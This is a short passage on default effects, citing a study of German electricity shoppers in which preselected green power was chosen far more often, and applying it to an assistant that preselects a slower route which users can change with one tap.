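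The option an assistant preselects can matter far more than what it displays. Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz reported in 2015 on an experiment with about 42,000 German households shopping for electricity online. Among customers who bought a contract, about 7% chose green power when they had to tick a box to get it, and about 69% did when the box was already ticked. An assistant that preselected the slow route and let the user change it with one tap might therefore spare other people much more than a label would. The assistant would also learn a little from the tap about how much of a hurry the user was in, though much less than it would from a $3 charge.
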